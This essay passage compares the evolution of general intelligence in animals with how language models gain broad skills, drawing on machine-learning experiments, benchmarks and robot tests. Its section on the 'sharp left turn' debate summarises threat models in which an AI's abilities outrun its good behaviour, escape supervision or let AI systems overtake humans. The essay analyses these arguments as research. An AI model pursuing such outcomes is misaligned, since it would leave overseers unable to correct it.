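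The trade-off also explains why some networks learn the general method first and later lose it. Suppose that memorising 1,000 tasks adds 8,000 units of complexity and reduces loss by 0.01 units per training example. Memorising then becomes the better strategy after 800,000 examples. With 2,000 tasks, it adds 16,000 units of complexity, and it may reduce loss by only 0.005 units per example because the general method is now nearly as accurate. The switch would then come after 3.2 million examples, so doubling the number of tasks would make the general method last four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that the time to this switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

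It is unclear whether the general method ever becomes permanent. In Raventós's experiments, training for four times as long did not change the threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that above some critical number of tasks, a network never goes back to memorising. But an experiment that ends too soon can't distinguish a network that never goes back from one that would do so much later. This may not matter much to companies, because they also stop training at some point.

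*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examined how the spread of training tasks, rather than their number, affects generalization. If each task is a point on a globe, the networks trained only on tasks within a certain angle of the north pole and were then tested on tasks near the south pole. They succeeded only if the training area extended about 120 degrees from the north pole, covering three-quarters of the surface. The angle was about the same however many dimensions the tasks had. A million similar tasks may therefore do less for generality than a smaller number of very different ones.

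Two other studies suggest that the change also occurs in other set-ups. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found the threshold even when the training tasks followed a pattern instead of being spread evenly, and its position did not depend on the choice of test tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduced the change in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. In that model, longer training worsened performance on new tasks when there were few training tasks and improved it when there were many.

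All of these experiments used small, artificial problems in which every task has the same form. They make it plausible that varied text pushed language models from memorising towards general methods, but we can't infer from them where the threshold lies for law or cookery. A model could also be far above the threshold for one kind of problem and below it for another.

### Problems with answers a program can check

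From 2024, companies added a large amount of reinforcement learning to the training of language models. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks its final answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this raised one model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

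Training a model on one kind of problem can improve it at others. In early 2025 Tian Xie and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 5,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and its scores on mathematics competitions also rose. Later that year Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models that had improved at mathematics and found that most had gained little in other subjects. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them.

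Part of the improvement from reinforcement learning may come from abilities the model already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded one model at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards helped models from other companies much less, and other researchers suspected that this model had already seen the test questions. Yang Yue and colleagues found that when a model could try each problem many times, the version without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as the version with it. This suggests that the training mostly made good answers more frequent.

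Those experiments used relatively small models and short training, so they are a poor guide to what the method can do now. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how, by late 2026, AI had contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids move. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. But answers are easiest to check in mathematics and programming, so strong results there don't show how far the training transfers to subjects without such checks.

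### Whether benchmark scores share a common factor

Researchers can apply factor analysis to AI models as they do to animals, treating each model as an individual and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a task. In 2023 David Ilić analysed more than 1,000 language models on a public leaderboard and found one factor that explained 85% of the variance in their scores. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, which together explained 82%. Either way, models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, far more consistently than mice or tamarins do.

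The correlation between language models' scores on different tests is weaker evidence of a shared ability than it seems, because the models differ enormously in size and in how much text they trained on. If one company trains its model on ten times as much law, chemistry and programming as another, its model will probably score higher in all three, even if nothing it learned about law helps with chemistry. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that the main factor in models' test scores rose steadily with the amount of computing power used in training. The factor is therefore more like G, which is measured across species with different brains, than like g, which is measured within one species.

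Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of the same few originals, so they are no more independent than ten monkey species descended from one leaf-eating ancestor. Most of the benchmarks in these studies were written tests, so a factor found in them can't show whether a model that is good at law would also be good at folding towels.

Robot control is a more demanding comparison because it differs so much from writing. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, compared 21 language models' robot skill with their scores on 13 programming benchmarks. The rank correlation was strong, at 0.81, but some correlation is expected because these models control a robot by writing code.

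The newest leading models scored well above what their programming scores predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the prediction. On this scale, 400 points means ten times the odds of beating a rival, so its odds were about nine times what was expected. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, or about three times the expected odds. Adding general benchmark scores to the prediction hardly changed these gaps. A common factor may therefore describe most models fairly well and still miss a large, separate improvement in one skill.

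### Where ability stays uneven

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how large the differences between skills can be. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written.

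GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Most people would find the laundry easier than finding checkmate on a chessboard, which was also one of the ten tasks.

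Specialised systems are still better at some kinds of movement. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulated test, in which four leading language models did far better than specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then succeeded once the instructions mentioned the handles.

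Kelly and colleagues tested for unevenness in a different way, by collecting questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and across a whole family.

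Random errors alone would cause some of that drop. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

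Other visual mistakes are consistent. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf with room for two more books. When asked whether two more would fit, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered no on all three attempts. Elorian, which builds its own AI models, presumably chose its most striking examples, but they show that some mistakes are more than occasional slips.

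### Broad data and skills added one by one

A model can acquire a skill because its broad training happens to support it, or because a company noticed the skill was missing and trained for it. Broad training gives a model abilities nobody planned. Targeted training can also cover a great many jobs, but each job needs its own data or practice environment, much as a lineage of specialist animals needs a new module for each new problem.

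It is hard to tell whether a model's skill at controlling robots transferred from other training or came from training on robot data. Until recently, language models could mostly only plan for a robot, while other software moved it. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could specify the gripper's exact positions itself, and that it briefly ranked above specialised robot models on one benchmark, though it paused for seconds between movements. Huxiu's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) describes a test by the chip company Nvidia in which Astra succeeded at 66.3% of attempts to pick up and place objects, without being trained on robot data for the test. Its success looks like transfer from text and images.

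However, Astra had probably already been trained on robot data. Hu (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra降维打击具身智能？*, quotes Wang Qian, the founder of a robotics company, as saying that OpenAI had bought large amounts of robot data and trained Astra on some of it. Wang has a commercial reason to play down a rival's achievement, but the article also cites a report by the bank Nomura that OpenAI had bought about 10 million hours of such data. Playground believes that robot-specific training explains the newest models' lead, though it can't confirm this from public results.

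Comparing versions within two families of models supports that explanation. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average programming percentile rose from 79 to 86, and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the programming percentile rose much more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. If robot skill came mainly from general programming ability, Gemini's robot rating should have risen more than Astra's.

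Training on broad data probably still accounts for most of the range of models' abilities. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and do some arithmetic before companies trained models heavily on particular skills, and nobody has produced comparable range from reinforcement learning on games alone. Training on particular skills seems to account for much of the recent improvement in mathematics, programming and robot control, but it works far better on a model that has already learned from text, so its contribution depends partly on that earlier training.

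No one outside the companies can put a percentage on either, because most of the training data is secret. A direct test would be to train two large models the same way, except that one sees no robot data, and compare how well they do laundry.

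## How far the animal explanations apply to machines

In a 2017 reply to Burkart and colleagues, Kay Holekamp and Risto Miikkulainen argued that a theory of general intelligence should account for every species that has it and also predict when machines will develop it, which is more than most biologists ask. They thought the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that changing conditions reward flexible behaviour, could do this but the cultural intelligence hypothesis could not.

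An explanation can be right about animals and still not apply to machines, because it may depend on something machines don't have, such as helpless young. But if the explanation is that a certain kind of problem favours general learning, training machines on that kind of problem is a fair way to test it.

### What the machine results support

Stephens's account of when learning evolves applies well to machines. In his theory, learning evolves when conditions change between generations but not within them. Prices in the price-list experiments similarly changed between shops but stayed fixed within each one, and networks trained on enough lists learned to work out new prices. Their learning was narrow, as it was in the flies, because they could only infer prices.

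Of the explanations for general intelligence in animals, the need to solve varied problems has the most support from machines. Networks trained on a single game stayed narrow however skilful they became, and the broadest abilities came from training on text, which covers far more subjects than any set of games. Training on many tasks was not enough to produce broad abilities when the tasks were as similar as those in XLand.

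Limits on size can favour a general method or work against it. Scarce food tends to keep an animal from evolving a general mechanism, but in the price-list experiments a smaller network switched to the general method after fewer lists. Small language models got worse at new types of task when Google trained them to follow instructions. A tight limit may therefore favour a general method only if the method is simple enough to fit within it.

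Competition made AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek teams more skilful, but little of what they learned helped with other tasks. This is only weak evidence against Humphrey's idea about apes, because apes also had to find food and raise young. Rivalry might broaden a mind that already handles many problems, which these experiments didn't test.

Social learning mattered much more for machines than Holekamp and Miikkulainen expected, since the most general machines learned from text, which other minds produced. But Holekamp and Miikkulainen were right that something besides social learning has to reward a learner for having many skills. In language models, the training task does this. Text therefore supplied both the culture to learn from and the variety that rewards having many skills, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

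Holekamp and Miikkulainen also stressed the role of the body. An octopus or a monkey has flexible limbs, so a small improvement in its brain can change its behavior, which selection can act on. GPT-3 had no limbs and could still translate and do arithmetic, so a body isn't necessary for a broad range of abilities. It may still matter for some of them, since language models did badly on the laundry task.

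### How training differs from evolution

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people often imagine AI systems with features that only evolved animals need, such as a continuous life and learning from individual experience. The table draws partly on his comparison. A network's weights are the numbers that training changes.

| | Evolution of an animal | Training of a language model |
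|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser changes | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | Weights, which hold the skills themselves |
| Source of experience | One individual's life | Data from millions of people |
| What a new individual starts with | Genes, and whatever it can learn from others | An exact copy of the trained weights |
| Language and culture | Ancestors had to invent them | Present in the data from the start |
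| Source of the tasks | Habitat, rivals and partners | Designers' choices |
| Source of energy | The animal and its parents | The company |

A dune hen may spend years learning to open seed cases, but her chicks don't inherit the skill. At most, they inherit genes that make such skills easier to learn. If training teaches a network the same skill, every copy of the network has it immediately. Evolution could therefore produce skilled animals in a changing world only by producing good learners, whereas training can give a network thousands of skills directly. A network can know a great deal and still be slow to learn something new, which would be odd in an animal.

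In Muthukrishna's simulations, cumulative culture requires accurate copying. Neural networks meet that condition because they can be copied exactly. But knowledge accumulates only if somebody also adds to it, which copying alone doesn't do.

Language is of little use to the first speaker if nobody else can understand it. Machines do not face this problem, because a network trained on human text learns a language that already exists, from billions of examples of people using it to explain things. Ngo acknowledged in 2020 that evolution had lacked this advantage.

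Designers can also make a rare problem common in training. If a hen meets a certain snake once in her life, selection on how she handles it is weak, but a company can train a network on a rare emergency a million times. This helps only with problems the designers have thought of and can reproduce. Ngo pointed out that even the best video games of 2020 fell far short of reproducing the ways a hand can use objects, so if handling tools was important in human evolution, it would be hard to give a simulated agent the same experience.

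The life-history filter hardly applies to machines. Unlike a young animal, a half-trained network can be useless for months without any risk of dying, because the company training it pays for its electricity. A chick also has to grow and train its own brain, whereas a network can be trained once and copied, which spreads the energy used in training over every copy. If training a network took as much energy as a million hens eat in their lives, and ten million copies went into use, each copy's share would be a tenth of a hen's lifetime food.

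Energy still matters for machines, because a larger network uses more of it for every answer, and the supply of chips and power limits how large networks can be. In animals, starvation can stop a larger brain from evolving by killing those with early versions of it, whereas the limits on machines affect what companies can afford to build and run.

### Whether AI will repeat the human jump

Some researchers expect AI to change as abruptly as our ancestors did. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, predicted a "sharp left turn", when a system begins to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares argued that the system won't need special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving specifically for rocket engineering. Soares's main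 worry was that the system's good behaviour would not carry over to new situations as well as its abilities did.

Soares gave two reasons. The first is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so different systems should tend towards the same general methods. The second is that, in the one case we can examine, natural selection produced a species that soon outdid all others in speed, altitude and the weight it could carry. But it took a whole species many generations to build aircraft. The human example is therefore better evidence that a population of AI systems could overtake us than that a single system could.

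Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human jump had a specific cause, which was culture. Animals learn all their lives, but almost all of that learning disappears when they die. Once our ancestors could pass on a good part of it, knowledge built up far faster than genes could change.

By Pope's rough calculation, a brain that changes twice a second makes about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if only one change in 10,000 entered the culture, that would be 120,000 changes for each round of selection. Counting a change in one brain as equal to a round of selection on a whole population is hard to justify. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still make about 120 changes for each round.

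Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste. Companies use most of their computing power to train one large network and keep the result, rather than training millions of small networks and deleting everything but a slightly better starting point. They usually start again for the next model, but reusing the old work would save little. If each model takes ten times as much computing as the one before, all the earlier models together took about 11% as much as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on).

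Pope still thought AI could advance very fast, either by helping with AI research or by seeking out its own training data. But Pope expected these advances to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, with new abilities depending on new data instead of appearing in every field at once.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in setting evolution aside completely, since we rarely ignore a past case just because we understand its cause and that cause doesn't directly apply to the new one. This is reasonable, but the human case is much weaker evidence about AI if the cause is missing. It matters more whether AI training has a bottleneck of its own.

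Whatever a language model works out during a conversation is lost afterwards unless somebody saves it or trains a network on it. A comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* contrasts this with mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics despite receiving no new data. AlphaZero also kept improving by playing against itself. The language models of 2023 couldn't reliably improve in this way, and the commenter thought progress might be very sudden once somebody made it work.

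Others in the discussion expected this kind of learning to improve gradually, because early versions would be less efficient than training on existing text. It also requires a system to recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one, as in games and mathematics. Later developments fit these replies fairly well, because the clearest gains from reinforcement learning have come in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

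Another commenter suggested that AI could still get a large boost from human culture. A good student chooses better books, learns more from them and so becomes better at choosing. A model that became able to judge what it reads might likewise suddenly learn much more from text it had already seen. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists, but Pope's argument doesn't rule it out.

Even a much more intelligent system may be limited by how long experiments take. In one comment's example, a person needs a week to plan an experiment that has a 50% chance of success, while an AI system needs an hour and has a 75% chance. If the experiment takes three weeks to run, the person averages 0.5 successes every 28 days and the AI averages 0.75 about every 21 days. The AI plans more than a hundred times as fast but is only about twice as productive.

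Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes sets out the case for the comparison with evolution but concludes that the comparison isn't very good. Byrnes prefers to imagine an intelligent designer who sets up the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, this moves the question from generations to supervision, meaning how far a system can learn and change before anyone corrects it.

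The same overview cites Jan Kulveit's argument that researchers don't know which human innovation mattered most. It could have been symbolic language, more accurate imitation or a new kind of social group. This weakens Pope's case somewhat, because it is hard to rule out an AI equivalent of an innovation we can't identify. It weakens Soares's case at least as much, because it is hard to predict another such event from one that nobody can explain.

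Ngo took a middle position in an interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), saying that training resembles evolution in some ways and learning within a brain in others. Ngo expected AI systems' abilities to build up noticeably instead of in a single leap. Systems would outdo people first at tasks lasting minutes or hours, then days, and only later at projects lasting months. Ngo thought that moving from week-long tasks to ones lasting a couple of months might be no harder than moving from day-long tasks to week-long ones.

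So far, progress has looked more like this than like a sharp left turn. It has been very fast but uneven, and large gains in one skill have often followed training aimed at that skill. This doesn't refute Soares, who was describing systems more capable than any that existed at the time and gave no date.

### Easy and hard paths since 2020

The hard-paths hypothesis, that few task environments readily lead an optimiser to general intelligence, has become less plausible as a forecast about AI. Ngo proposed it in 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, and thought it plausible that models trained only on language would stop improving before they could reason. Ngo saw GPT-3's skill with language as a little like Deep Blue's skill at chess, because both machines did well at an impressive task without having general intelligence.

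But Ngo also saw GPT-3 as a reason to doubt the hypothesis, and agreed that the training environment seemed to matter less than expected. In the 2022 interview with Filan, he called GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples perhaps the best case so far of a system becoming broader as it grew. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, had expected general AI to take longer than many colleagues did, partly because of hard paths. He also came to doubt the hypothesis, writing that GPT-3's generality had made it seem more likely that designing a suitable environment would not be too hard.

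In 2020 Ngo asked what researchers would do if they had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't know what to train on, then the lack of good environments was holding them back. Internet text turned out to be a good environment that they already had. Training on it, and then on instructions and checkable problems, took models much further than Ngo had thought likely, without anyone having to recreate group hunting or a long childhood.

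Ngo suggested that a model might need thousands or even millions of example theories before it could reason scientifically instead of repeating what it had read. AI's contribution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows that models can now go beyond what people already knew, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about sciences where a new theory may take years to test.

Part of the hypothesis may still be right. Most of the environments that researchers tried before text, including chess, Go and video games, produced narrow skill, so environments that lead readily to general intelligence may well be rare. We also can't tell whether progress from training on text alone would have levelled off as Ngo suspected, because companies added other kinds of training.

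The success of training machines on text is very weak evidence about whether evolution had an easy path to general intelligence. People wrote that text after they had evolved general intelligence, and it contains their explanations, arguments and corrected mistakes. No animal's ancestors had anything like it to learn from.

### Whether one general system is the best design

An animal has to carry all its abilities in one body and can't borrow a skill it lacks from another animal. Software can call on other software, so Drexler argued that AI could be general as a whole without containing any general system. He described a large collection of services, each built for a limited task such as translating a text or designing a part. No single task needs every ability, and when a new task comes up, existing services build a system for it.

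In the break-even model, this moves the general mechanism out of the hen and into a workshop that makes modules for her. She no longer has to support F, although someone still has to support the workshop. Drexler argued that the workshop doesn't need to be a single mind with its own goals. He also thought this would be safer, because engineers could test each part separately and use competing systems to check each other's work.

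Drexler allowed for some generality within the parts. A translation system, for example, benefits from knowing a lot about the world even if it only translates. He also thought it plausible that only broad, human-like experience can give a system a general ability to learn. But he believed engineers could then extract particular skills from such a system and put them into smaller systems.

The main reason to expect a single system, which Ngo gave in the interview with Filan, is that training works very well when it adjusts a whole system at once, because all the parts come to fit together. Separate systems have to coordinate across boundaries that somebody else designed, which is likely to be less efficient.

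Companies have since combined the two ideas by training one broad model and using it for many services, as DeepMind did with SIMA 2. Drexler was right that people would mostly want AI to carry out particular tasks, but broad ability has not come mainly from building a separate narrow system for each one.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that even humans are general. They argue that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed and that we don't notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is poor at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Humans are also much worse than bats at echolocation.

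Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered an earlier version of this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every possible environment. He considers human brains general because they could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

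They are right about that, but it isn't a good reason to call humans specialised, because general intelligence doesn't require the ability to solve every possible problem. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human skill at chess is limited. But he can play a game that none of his distant ancestors played, which is an example of generality.

Two of the paper's other arguments have similar weaknesses. It appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem doesn't favour specialists over generalists. It also argues that limited energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This would be true if the tasks had nothing in common, but a network that learns arithmetic can use it in both chemistry and accounting.

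The case for specialists is stronger when the goal is the best possible performance at one task. DeepMind's AlphaFold made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that problem. Training a network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them if the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. Some large language models reduce this conflict by sending each piece of text through only some of their parts. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation, though it could equally be a way of making one system more general.

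They also doubt that models which write one token at a time can do long tasks, because mistakes add up. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining an answer, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time (0.99^100) and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. But this assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. Models trained by reinforcement learning have learned to recheck their steps, and they solve problems that need far more than 1,000 tokens.

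Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The researchers would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. This ability to learn is very close to what biologists mean by general intelligence in an animal, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about the word "general".

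The practical disagreement is about how to divide up the work. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. That makes sense if the aim is to be the best at each job and both are common enough to justify their own systems. But many jobs come up only occasionally, and building a specialist for them may not seem worthwhile to anyone. A general system that does those jobs fairly well may then be the best one available.
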